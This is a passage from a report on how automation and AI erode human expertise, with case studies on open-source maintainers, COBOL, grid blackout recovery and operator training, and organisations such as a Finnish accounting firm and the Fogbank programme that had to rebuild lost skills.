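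Two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly wrote that the burden of security "shouldn't fall on an individual open source maintainer", and that companies using the software should contribute money or developers' time, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A post to a European network operators' mailing list, *xz incident shows the need for structural change*, blamed a shortage of both new and experienced contributors. Money can quickly give a maintainer more hours, but a second person needs longer to learn the code. The attack may have made it harder to bring in that person by giving maintainers more reason to distrust strangers who offer to help.

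XZ Utils is still active and released a new version in December 2026. But one person made all 22 changes to one of the team's code repositories over a recent year, according to mid-2026 figures from the tracking site Ecosyste.ms.

### COBOL and mainframes

Outsiders cannot run these measurements on the private code of banks and governments. Much of their oldest code is in COBOL, a programming language designed around 1960 for business records. It often runs on mainframes, large computers that process huge numbers of transactions. Organisations keep these systems because they work and replacing them is expensive and risky. The people who wrote them are retiring, and few young programmers learn COBOL.

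In April 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in unemployment claims, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. The appeal shows that the state expected to need more COBOL programmers than it had, but not how many it had. It does not show that old code was the reason people waited for their benefits, because a surge that large also strains websites, phone lines and the staff who decide difficult claims.

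Volunteers would also have had only part of the missing knowledge. An experienced programmer can learn a new language fairly quickly, but still has to learn how one state's benefits system works and why it treats certain claims differently. At NATS, too, the scarce knowledge was about how two particular systems worked together.

Most COBOL is private, so researchers cannot count it the way they count public code. Articles about COBOL often quote a worldwide total of lines still in use or an average age for its programmers. These figures are weak evidence without an explanation of who counted what. Even an accurate average age would not show whether a particular agency depends on one person or twenty.

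### How coding agents could replace the veterans

AI could end some of this dependence. Coding agents can now read a large, unfamiliar program, explain what each part does, write the missing documentation and translate it all into a newer language. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers in 2015 what would protect a project from losing its main authors, documentation was by far the most common answer. Busy maintainers tend to postpone writing it. An agent could help with the new maintainers' main obstacle, lack of time, and with the inexperience that some of them mentioned, but it could not give them permission to change a project whose owner had vanished.

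Translating old code is also easier to check than many other uses of AI, because the new program's results can be compared with the old one's. An agency can run both versions on ten years of past claims and investigate every difference. The agency doesn't need a veteran for this as long as the two versions agree.

The check covers only situations that occur in the records, and it cannot show whether the old program was right. Suppose a benefits program rounds payments down for people who first claimed before 1987. An agent can find and copy the rule, but the code may not show whether it comes from a law, a court settlement or a mistake. If the only person who knows has retired, the translated program will be easier to read but no easier to change safely. Agencies could therefore use agents to list such rules before the maintainers who can explain them leave.

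Some evidence suggests that AI handles visible patterns better than hidden logic. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues (not the team that ran the fractions trials) of hundreds of thousands of AI-written changes to public code. The changes removed more superficial flaws than they added. But they added more bugs that appear when the program runs than they removed, and they introduced security problems at nearly twice the rate they fixed them. The newest agents are better than those that wrote many of these changes, so these rates may have fallen.

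An organisation could test its dependence on a veteran directly by introducing a fault into an old system that nobody on the staff has seen before. If a newcomer with an agent could repair it about as quickly and safely as the veteran, the organisation would no longer depend on the veteran for that kind of repair.

### Code that nobody on the staff understands

The same tools could create a new version of the problem. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, AI generates about three-quarters of the new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. How well engineers come to understand this code may depend on how carefully they review it, but a logged approval doesn't show whether they read the code carefully or skimmed it.

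Wheeler argues that this makes the bus factor meaningless. Writing a piece of code used to force a person to understand it, at least for a while, so authorship was reasonable evidence of knowledge. Now a developer can add a thousand lines without understanding them, or thoroughly understand a system that other people or tools wrote. Wheeler holds that no change to the formula can solve this, because the logs do not show who understands the code. Other writers use "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between the code a team has and the code it understands.

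Wheeler cites data from Faros, which tracks the work of thousands of developers, as evidence that review is weakening. The share of code changes that teams accepted without review rose sharply, and incidents per change tripled. These figures do not measure understanding, and incidents can increase for other reasons, such as larger changes.

Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated how the bus factor would change if developers got no credit for AI-written lines. They found that in files that linked to a ChatGPT conversation, developers had copied an average of 39 percent of the suggested code. They then removed 39 percent of each developer's added lines in 10 to 50 percent of the files in 24 well-known projects. The bus factor fell in 86 of 120 simulations, typically by two people. For Microsoft's code editor VS Code, it fell from 18 to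 16 when half of the files were affected.

The simulation assumes that people learn nothing from code they copy, which is too pessimistic for anyone who reads that code. But it may also understate the effect of today's agents, which write far more than 39 percent of the code in some projects. The formula that Cury and Avelino used captures little of this effect because it depends on the logarithm of the number of lines. If AI had written 90 percent of a developer's lines in a file, removing them would lower a typical score for knowledge of that file only from about 2.8 to 2.3.

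Wheeler probably goes too far in calling the bus factor meaningless. Someone who has approved hundreds of changes to a program is still likely to know more about it than someone who has never opened it. How much more would have to be measured, and Wheeler presents no new data. The weaker claim that the logs now overstate how many people understand a system, by an unknown amount, is convincing. The methods described above also cannot return a bus factor of zero, because they are based on the assumption that somebody knows the code. Zero is the correct figure for a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied.

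If an agent can repair a program when it fails, the staff may never need to understand the code themselves. But if the agent is unavailable or keeps misdiagnosing the fault, an engineer has to work out the code from scratch, with no author to call. Debugging was also the skill that suffered most among the developers who learned with AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

Some developers are already reluctant to work without AI. Wheeler reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI, tried in 2026 to measure how much AI speeds up programming but could not get a reliable estimate. The main reason was that developers increasingly refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Their refusal means that few of them were getting any practice at working without it, though it does not show that they were unable to do so.

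Wheeler proposes judging understanding by what people can do. A manager could ask engineers to predict how the system will respond to an unfamiliar input, to find the place where a given change belongs, or to explain an odd design decision. The number who succeed without AI would be a better bus factor than any count of authors. Wheeler also predicts that teams with a high author-based bus factor but poor understanding will struggle to resolve incidents. Companies could check this by giving several teams such a test and then comparing how long each takes to fix its next failures.

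## Grid control rooms and recovery from blackouts

North American regulators allow only people who have passed an exam to run the high-voltage grid from a control room, whereas anyone can maintain an open-source program. Several large power failures have tested these operators' skills. The failures are mainly relevant to the last step of the chain, in which a failure requires skills that people rarely use. The software involved followed fixed rules and was not AI.

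### What operators and their software do

Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds generation, turbines slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target of 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. Operators maintain this balance, keep voltages within limits, and leave enough spare capacity on the lines that losing any one would not overload the others. They spend much of a shift watching power flows, voltages and equipment, duties listed in O*NET OnLine's *Certified System Operator*. They also phone power stations, take lines out of service for repair, and adjust when a forecast is wrong.

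Software already does the fastest work. Relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and a control program adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds. Another program estimates the state of the whole grid every few minutes and simulates the loss of each important line. Operators decide how to respond to its warnings. Like airline pilots, they have supervised automation for decades.

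The decisions left to grid operators can be drastic. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 expected in an extreme winter (Kroposki 2025, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Power stations were also failing in the cold. As the frequency fell, operators ordered utilities to cut power to millions of people. The grid came within about five minutes of a point at which many more power stations could have disconnected, and Texas might then have needed a black start.

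### Restarting a dead grid

A black start restores a grid after a complete shutdown. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot start while the grid is dead. A few, often hydroelectric plants, can start without outside power. Operators first open switches to separate the dead grid into sections. They start one of the self-starting plants, use it to energise a line to a larger power station, and then connect customers a few at a time. The result is an island, a small working grid with no connection to any other. Operators build several islands and join them once their frequencies and voltages match.

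Connecting customers lowers the frequency much more on an island than on a full grid. Suppose an island runs on one 200-megawatt plant whose frequency settles 5 percent lower at full load than at no load. Connecting a town that uses 20 megawatts takes up a tenth of the plant's capacity and lowers the frequency by 0.25 hertz (0.1 × 0.05 × 50). On a grid with 25,000 megawatts of similar plants, the same town would lower it by 0.002 hertz. If the island's operators connected four such towns without correcting the frequency, they would lower it to 49 hertz, the level at which European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. Towns can also use more power than usual just after an outage, because all the refrigerators and heaters switch on together.

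Operators get almost no practice at black start during ordinary shifts. It also depends on remembering procedures and diagnosing unfamiliar faults, the skills that faded fastest in the experiments on forgetting. If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can avoid some of the difficulty by using that power to restore their own grid.

### 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio and cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The local utility, FirstEnergy, relied on an alarm program that, according to IT World Canada, gave operators visible and audible alerts about events on their grid. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the program stalled without alerting anyone. Its server failed about half an hour later. The stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later, much as the second computer at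 NATS did in 2023. Technicians restarted the main server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

Over the next hour, three major lines touched trees and disconnected. The operators heard no alarm and thought the grid was running normally. When people at a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped, the operators saw no sign of it on their own system and discounted the report. FirstEnergy's employees did not know that the software had stopped, according to EE Power's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. The regional coordinator should have caught what FirstEnergy missed, but an analyst there had switched off the automatic running of a monitoring program to fix an error and forgotten to switch it back on.

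These operators had not obviously lost their skill. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* describes an operator who was already worried about low voltage at 1:13 p.m., an hour before the alarms failed, and asked power stations for support. The first group of causes it lists is inadequate awareness of the situation at FirstEnergy. More practice at running the grid would not by itself have fixed this out-of-the-loop problem, and neither would more experts in the same room, who would all have been waiting for the same alarms. The neighbours who phoned were a better safeguard because they had their own instruments.

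A lack of training may still have mattered. Investigators calculated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. could have prevented the blackout from spreading. Nobody knows whether FirstEnergy's operators would have done this if they had understood how bad things were. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that the Task Force recommended better training and certification for operators. This suggests that the industry had never properly taught operators some of the skills they needed, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

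The North American Electric Reliability Council (now Corporation), or NERC, sets standards for the grid. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to the "decisions, actions, and the failure to act" of people and organisations rather than to software. That is fair, because software cannot be held responsible. But it can also lead readers to look for incompetent operators, when the operators were competent and their organisation had given them no way to tell whether an absence of alarms meant that the grid was normal or that the alarm system had failed.

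### 2015: restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and used the companies' own remote controls to open switches at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours at one company, Kyivoblenergo. The attackers also appear to have wiped files to stop staff from restoring power through the control system, according to an investigator in SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*.

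The companies switched to manual mode, sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Human skill clearly helped the recovery, but a loss of skill did not contribute to the failure.

The task was much easier than a black start, however, because the national grid was still running. The crews were reconnecting customers to a working supply and did not have to balance generation and demand on an isolated part of the grid. They needed to know which switches to close and in what order, but the company also needed enough crews, and switches that still worked by hand. An organisation can lose its fallback by removing manual controls or cutting crews, even if every remaining worker is fully skilled.

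In SecurityWeek, the security expert Robert M. Lee praised the Ukrainian operators for their ability to switch to manual mode. He thought a similar attack in the West would probably do less damage, but that operators there could find a resulting outage harder to deal with. Lee was giving an opinion, and nobody had run the same test on a Western utility, so the Ukrainian recovery doesn't prove that more automated countries have lost this ability, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Utilities could test their own ability by blocking remote control of a few substations during a drill and timing the crews.

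### 2025: the Iberian blackout and its restoration

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes this in *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel (ENTSO-E, 2026).

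The panel blamed a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid falls in output and power stations disconnecting in Spain. In the half hour before the collapse, operators calmed two oscillations, partly by connecting more lines, but these measures also tended to raise the voltage. Once generators started disconnecting in large numbers, the grid collapsed in about half a minute, too fast for anyone to intervene.

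Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), stressed in its report that its daily calculations had assumed that power stations would meet their legal obligations. It made 15 recommendations, chiefly a new voltage-control service covering all types of generation. Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in directing attention to the power stations. But ENTSO-E's summary of the causes does not mention a loss of operator skill either. Operators had so little time at the end that better manual skill could have helped only earlier in the day.

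Skill mattered more in the restoration. ENTSO-E (2025) published restoration times soon afterwards, and the table combines these with figures from Red Eléctrica and the trade publication Power Peak Digest.

| Spanish time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Blackout |
| 13:35 | The eastern part of the link between France and Spain has power |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight islands running |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start, after earlier attempts failed |
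| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal has power |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is restored |
| 07:00 | Red Eléctrica has restored 99.95 percent of demand |

Nothing like this blackout had happened before, so the operators had presumably only rehearsed a restoration on this scale. Their success is some evidence that people can carry out a rare procedure after learning it mainly from plans and drills. But this is only one case, and the operators had help from hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, by the EU energy regulator ACER. The restoration would have been harder if the blackout had also reached those two countries.

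Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for its first black-start plant. The published times do not show whether equipment or people caused the failed attempts, so attributing them to lost skill would be a guess. They do show that a country can depend on very few power stations, as it can on very few experts. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the panel called for black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage controls or protection systems. These tests also give plant staff practice, which may be as valuable as checking the machinery.

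### How many people could direct a restoration

There is no good public figure for how many certified operators work shifts at each balancing authority, the type of organisation that matches supply to demand in one part of the North American grid. The Federal Register (2025) gives an estimate of 97 balancing authorities. The *NERC Certification Requirements Cost Guide*, on an exam-preparation website, puts the number of certified operators at more than 10,000 but gives no source. Dividing the second figure by the first to get about 100 operators per authority would be misleading, because many certified people work for other kinds of grid organisation and some no longer work shifts.

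The certificate is also evidence only of what Becker calls general training. A restoration takes specific training in local facts, such as which plant can start without power from the grid and which line to energise first, so an operator from Texas could not simply take over in Quebec.

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for leave and training. A small control area with a single desk might employ five or six operators and have one on duty at night. If only two of them could lead a black start, the area would depend on reaching one of those two when phones and traffic lights might not be working.

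The number of capable people also affects how long a restoration takes. Suppose operators have to build eight islands, and each island needs one person's full attention for three hours. Eight people could finish in three hours, while two would need 12. During a blackout, substations operate their switches with batteries that last only hours, so a slow restoration can become harder as it goes on. The bus factor would not capture this problem, because it measures only whether anyone is left to do the work.

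Figures on age and turnover usually cover the whole utility industry. The US Department of Energy reported in 2017 that about a quarter of utility employees would be ready to retire within five years. That estimate included line workers, engineers and office staff, so the share in control rooms could be quite different. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classes power dispatching as a job that needs more than a year of on-the-job training. Learning to lead a restoration may take longer, but there is no public figure for how long.

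European operators publish no better numbers. ENTSO-E's timeline of the Iberian restoration gives the minute when lines and plants came back, but not how many people directed the work. Each operator could easily count those people, and regulators could ask for the count without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

### Training and simulators

One of NERC's mandatory US standards, PER-003-2, ensures that certified operators fill the posts that control the main grid in real time, according to a notice from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC says operators choose one of four exams based on their role and keep the certificate by completing continuing education every three years. US nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of recent shifts to keep their licences active, but the NERC certificate has no such requirement.

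Another standard, PER-005-2, requires companies to list the tasks that matter for reliability and train people systematically to do them. They must verify at least once that each operator can perform the assigned tasks. Companies responsible for the most critical limits on the grid must also use a simulator, or something similar, for emergency training. The restoration standards, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, add yearly restoration training for operators and two regional drills, exercises or simulations a year, which can be tabletop discussions or full simulator sessions.

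Verifying a skill "at least once" is weak protection against skill decay. An operator could pass in the first year, attend every course afterwards and still be unable to do the task ten years later. Annual restoration training reduces that risk, but attendance records do not show how well operators performed. Companies keep their training records themselves and do not submit them to the regulator, according to a FERC supporting statement. Inspectors can ask to see them, but researchers have no ready way to compare operators' results across the industry.

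It is unclear how much the training helps. North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, which is encouraging. But the rules that followed it covered tree trimming, monitoring and coordination between companies as well as training, and any of these could be the reason. Researchers could test the training directly by giving randomly chosen operators extra simulator sessions, then comparing them with other operators on a restoration exercise that neither group had seen. The exercise should include failed starts and lines that trip repeatedly, as happened in Spain and Portugal, because a drill in which every switch works would mostly test whether operators remember the plan.

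NERC bases the content of its certification exams on a survey of what certified operators do in their jobs. If AI took over a task, operators might report that they rarely do it, and the exam could drop it even though they would need to do it during an outage. NERC could avoid this by also asking which tasks operators would have to do if the software failed.

### How far AI has entered the control room

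Kroposki, of a US national laboratory, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades, beginning with programs that imitated experts' decisions. The newer question is whether AI only forecasts or also advises operators and acts on the grid.

Forecasting is the most established use of AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a way to make forecasts more accurate and reliable. Control room operators probably lose little practice as a result, since they already worked from forecasts made by other people and programs.

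AI systems that advise operators are at an earlier stage. ERCOT writes that decision-support systems can give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments. NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes a virtual assistant for operators, which the US laboratory is developing on a simulator of the western North American grid. An international working group at CIGRE, an association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, partly because operators now face more data than they can easily absorb. No operator of a large grid appears to have let a machine-learning system switch lines or direct recovery from a blackout by itself.

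AI advice could affect operators' skill more than older automation did. Existing software does the fast calculations and leaves operators to interpret the results. An AI that gave good advice would take over some of that interpretation, so operators would get even less practice at diagnosis than the little they get now. Because the standards require a certified person at the desk, the number of operators might not fall, and a regulator who only counted certificates would miss the loss of skill.

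There is a strong case for some of these tools. Kroposki points out that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms, and an AI that picked out the few important ones could help operators notice a real emergency. But operators who relied on it could repeat FirstEnergy's mistake of assuming that silence meant all was well. A partial remedy is to send the system a harmless test event every few minutes and have a separate display warn operators if no alarm appears. This would show that the system was still running, but not that it was classifying every alarm correctly.

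No published study has measured whether AI makes grid operators less able to work without it. Evidence from pilots and doctors is a reason to check, but it can't be used to estimate the size of any effect in control rooms. Many control centres already have the simulators to test operators before and after AI is introduced, as has been suggested for doctors, but the first test would have to take place before the tools are in daily use.

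## Organisations that lost a skill and had to rebuild it

An accounting firm, the US nuclear weapons programme and Britain's submarine builders each found that they could no longer do something they had once done well, whereas the grid operators in those blackouts mostly still had the skills they needed. These three cases are relevant to the last step of the chain because they show how long an organisation may wait for a skill it suddenly needs. Only the accounting firm lost its skill to automation, and its software was not AI in today's sense because it applied tax rules that the supplier had programmed. The other two lost theirs because the work stopped for years.

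### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described a Finnish firm of nearly 1,000 people whose services include doing other companies' accounts, first in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and more fully in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

The skill was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, and in Finland it may write off different amounts in its accounts and in its tax return. If it writes off €10,000 this year in its accounts but €25,000 for tax, someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. Unrecorded differences build up over the years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

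In 2008 the firm bought software that did nearly all of this. (The firm used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper.) Accountants typed in what an asset had cost and how to write it off, and the software produced a finished tax form. They remained legally responsible for the result but stopped examining it. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied the answer the software suggested. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations.

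The firm's one precaution was to make one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. It encouraged the others to attend outside training but didn't require it, and it never tested them. The firm came to depend largely on that one accountant for the skill.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountant who knew the rules disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. The others had to do the work in spreadsheets.

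The people planning the change could not say what the new system needed because they did not know everything the old one had done. They left out a function they took for a "luxury feature", but it allocated the differences between accounts and tax. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 paper, nobody had made the allocations for up to two years.

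Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the work. The firm discovered at the same time that some staff had lost skills (deskilling) and others had never acquired them (never-skilling).

### The loop from reliance to lost skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop:

1. The work is tedious, so accountants hand it to the software, which makes their job easier at once.
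2. The software makes no visible mistakes, so they stop worrying about it.
3. They stop following what it does, keeping up with tax law and checking its reports.
4. Their skill fades or never develops.
5. The work would now be harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

In a second loop, the software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants' skill declines further. Practice would also have made the work easier, but only after months or years. The researchers adapted this model from the management writer Peter Senge, who describes how a quick remedy can weaken a slower and better one. Their example is a tired person who drinks coffee and never sleeps properly.

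The interviews support some of these steps better than others. Accountants described trusting the software, ignoring its explanations and paying little attention in training. The fifth step is harder to observe, because nobody notices that a task has become more difficult while a machine is doing it. The best evidence for it came after the software was gone, when the struggling accountants pleaded with managers to automate the work again.

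Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and they were recalling events from years before. Nobody had tested their skills. They also had a reason to stress how badly things went, since they wanted the software back. Still, outsiders noticed the missing allocations, and the case shows more of the steps from automation to dependence on one expert than any of the others, lacking only a fall in hiring.

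### How the accountants relearned the work

The firm first called in consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. As at NATS, the supplier understood the customer's work better than the customer did. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without the consultants.

The accountants then taught themselves. They studied tax law and the old software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments. They could still open old client records in the retired program, so they worked backwards from its results to find out how it had calculated them. The firm held workshops on example cases, sent people on courses run by the chamber of commerce and had them write manuals. This time attendance was compulsory. Managers also wanted the whole team to have the knowledge, not just its leader.

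By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The lost skill had made consultants, courses and corrections necessary, and people took longer over their work because they were learning. The total is hard to express in money. One accountant, who had previously done fixed assets as a sideline, now spent most of her time on them, but much of the extra time was due to losing the software, because even fully skilled accountants would have needed longer with a spreadsheet.

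### Fogbank

In 2000 the United States began a programme to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarines. The work needed a classified material called Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programme, had kept few records of how to make Fogbank. Almost everyone who knew how had retired or left, and the plant was gone except for a small pilot facility.

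Unlike the accounting firm, NNSA knew this from the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning, to practise in the pilot facility in the meantime and to consider a substitute material. It did not fully carry out any of these plans. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The pilot facility lost its funding for a time. NNSA dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

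In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills

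The last item shows that a delay in one place can endanger skills in another. The technicians had nothing to assemble, so NNSA had to pay to keep them ready.

NNSA disputed part of this account, denying that it had lost the recipe but accepting that retirements had made it harder to build a new plant. Its reply appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The Center argued that GAO's findings showed bad management, not a lack of expertise.

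The dates suggest that the plant's late opening and the loss of skill both contributed to the delay. NNSA began making usable Fogbank in the spring of 2008, about two years after the new plant opened. It had originally allowed two years, so its estimate of the relearning time was roughly right, though the emergency effort may have sped up the work. If the plant had opened on time, the loss of skill might not have delayed the warhead, but NNSA would not have needed two years if it had kept the skill.

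### What a recipe leaves out

Even if NNSA had kept the recipe, it might still have been unable to make the material, because a recipe leaves out tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about weapons design in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers they interviewed at American weapons laboratories described relying on judgement acquired over years of working beside experienced colleagues. For example, computer models were only approximate, so designers had to know when to trust them.

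MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that this knowledge could disappear if weapons designers stopped designing and retired without training successors. Nuclear weapons would then have been "uninvented" in a limited sense. Later scientists could develop them again, helped by knowing that it was possible, but they would be reinventing more than copying. As evidence, the two sociologists noted that the Soviet Union and Britain both had detailed information from the American project, yet neither developed its first bomb faster than the Americans had.

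That comparison is suggestive, but the war had left both countries with fewer resources, which would also have slowed them down. Fogbank is a better test in one respect, because the same country was repeating its own work. It supports the claim that tacit knowledge can be lost, and shows that people can recover it within a few years if they have a plant, money and some surviving information.

### Britain's Astute submarines

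The British government ordered the first Astute-class nuclear submarines in 1997. In *Lessons from the United Kingdom's Astute Submarine Program* (2011), the research organisation RAND reported that almost 20 years had passed since the previous class, the Vanguard, was designed. The shipyard at Barrow delivered the last of those boats in 1999, so the gap in design was much longer than the gap in building.

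Employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Some people had stayed busy building surface ships, but a submarine is very different to design and build. Many suppliers had left the business when orders stopped, so parts the designers had hoped to reuse were no longer available.

The customer, the Ministry of Defence, had also lost skills, and with them its verification capacity, in this case the ability to tell whether its contractor was on course. It had cut its staff at the yard from about 50 to four and made GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, responsible for the design. It assumed that experienced government staff would move to industry, but many retired or changed careers. Nobody had a working system for tracking progress. The problems surfaced only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract, when the programme was already over three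 years late.

By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late, and the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the contract price. Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, provided help. The United States had kept designing and building submarines after the Cold War, so it still had people who knew how to do it.

The gap in work cannot explain the whole overrun, which had other causes that could have affected even a yard in full practice. GEC Marconi cut several hundred million pounds from its bid during negotiations, which left the price below even the ministry's own estimate. It also reduced its allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. The low original price made the overrun look larger. The yard then started building before the design was complete and had to rip out some of its work, new design software saved less than expected, and inflation was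 higher than the contract assumed.

RAND still calls the gap a big contributor. It concludes that the ministry should have budgeted for rebuilding the skill, not that Britain should have avoided the gap. The gap may also have caused some of the other mistakes, since experienced managers might have refused the price or waited for the design. A U.S. Naval Institute article (2012) includes management among the skills that fade when nobody is designing or building submarines.

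### Recovering from automation and from a pause

| | Accounting firm | Fogbank | Astute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why practice stopped | Software did the work | Production ended | No new design for almost 20 years |
| First clear sign of trouble | Questions from clients and the tax agency | Risk list in 2000, faulty batches in 2007 | Delays recognised in 2002 |
| Time | About two years to clear improvement | About two years from the plant's opening | First boat 57 months late |
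| Extra cost | No total | $69 million | £1.35 billion, from many causes |
| Who or what could help | Supplier's consultants, old records | Pilot plant, weapons laboratories, private companies | Electric Boat |

A pause in work is easier to notice than a loss of skill through automation. NNSA's managers could see that the plant had closed and the staff had gone. The accounting firm kept the same staff and sent out correct reports every year, so nothing prompted anyone to ask whether the staff still understood the reports.

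Recovery is probably easier after automation, though. NNSA had to build a plant and the submarine builders had to find new suppliers, but the accountants still had their clients, their records and one another. The timelines and costs of the two government programmes are therefore poor estimates of what an office would face if it lost an AI tool.

All three organisations got help from people who had kept some of the skill. That help might not be available if a whole profession handed the same task to AI at about the same time, because consultants and competitors would be out of practice too. An organisation looking for outside experts, as New Jersey did with COBOL, would find few and would have to wait until it had trained its own. Gan and Gan's reserve rule is meant to cover that delay.

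### The cases nobody writes up

These cases show what can happen but not how often it does. Auditors and researchers have little to write about when an organisation loses a skill and manages without it, and some failures stay hidden because they are embarrassing. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found the accounting firm's problem by chance, while interviewing 13 people there about automation in general.

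Readers can also mistake one firm for several, because it appears in the 2018 and 2023 papers and again in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations*, a comparison of three organisations by Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019). In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that human ability does not return by itself when an organisation withdraws an AI system, but cites the 2018 paper in support. Neither of Frimpong's two main examples of withdrawn systems provides another documented case of lost skill. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after finding it biased against women, but there is no independent account of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. The aftermath of a Dutch algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud is well documented, but Frimpong uses it to show harm to families and to trust in government,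 not a loss of skill.

The least troubled case is in GAO's report on Fogbank. NNSA was also refurbishing the B61 bomb, which needed a different material that NNSA no longer made. A failed attempt to develop a substitute added $11 million to the cost. Then the military dropped an outdated requirement, which made the original material acceptable again, and NNSA took what it needed from bombs it was dismantling. It finished on schedule in 2008 without relearning how to make the material.

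Even this was only a partial success. The government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds, each one cost almost twice as much as planned, and the finished bombs did not meet every objective. But the case shows that an organisation can sometimes get by on old stock or a lower standard, which may be much cheaper than rebuilding a skill. Neither would have helped the accounting firm, because its clients needed new tax returns every year.

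The 2018 paper cites a study by Sayed in which business software did not deskill the employees who used it. But those employees still had the software, so the study does not show how they would have managed without it.

Researchers could get a fairer picture by starting with a supplier's list of former customers instead of a firm already in trouble. The list would include firms that gave up the software without difficulty as well as those that had to call in consultants. Researchers could count the corrections each firm made to its tax returns before and after it gave up the software, and compare the counts with those of customers that kept it.

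## Whether people must remain able to check and replace AI

The Finnish accounting firm had to relearn its work because its clients still needed tax returns after the software was gone. Cases like this suggest that anyone who relies on AI should stay able to manage without it. The argument has five parts:

1. AI systems will sometimes fail, or someone will withdraw them.
2. Some of these failures will need people to notice or repair them.
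3. People can do that only with skills that fade without practice.
4. AI takes away the practice.
5. The human safeguard therefore weakens as reliance on AI grows.

Even if all of this is true, people must keep the skill only if losing the safeguard would do serious harm and nothing cheaper could replace it.

### How well the premises hold up

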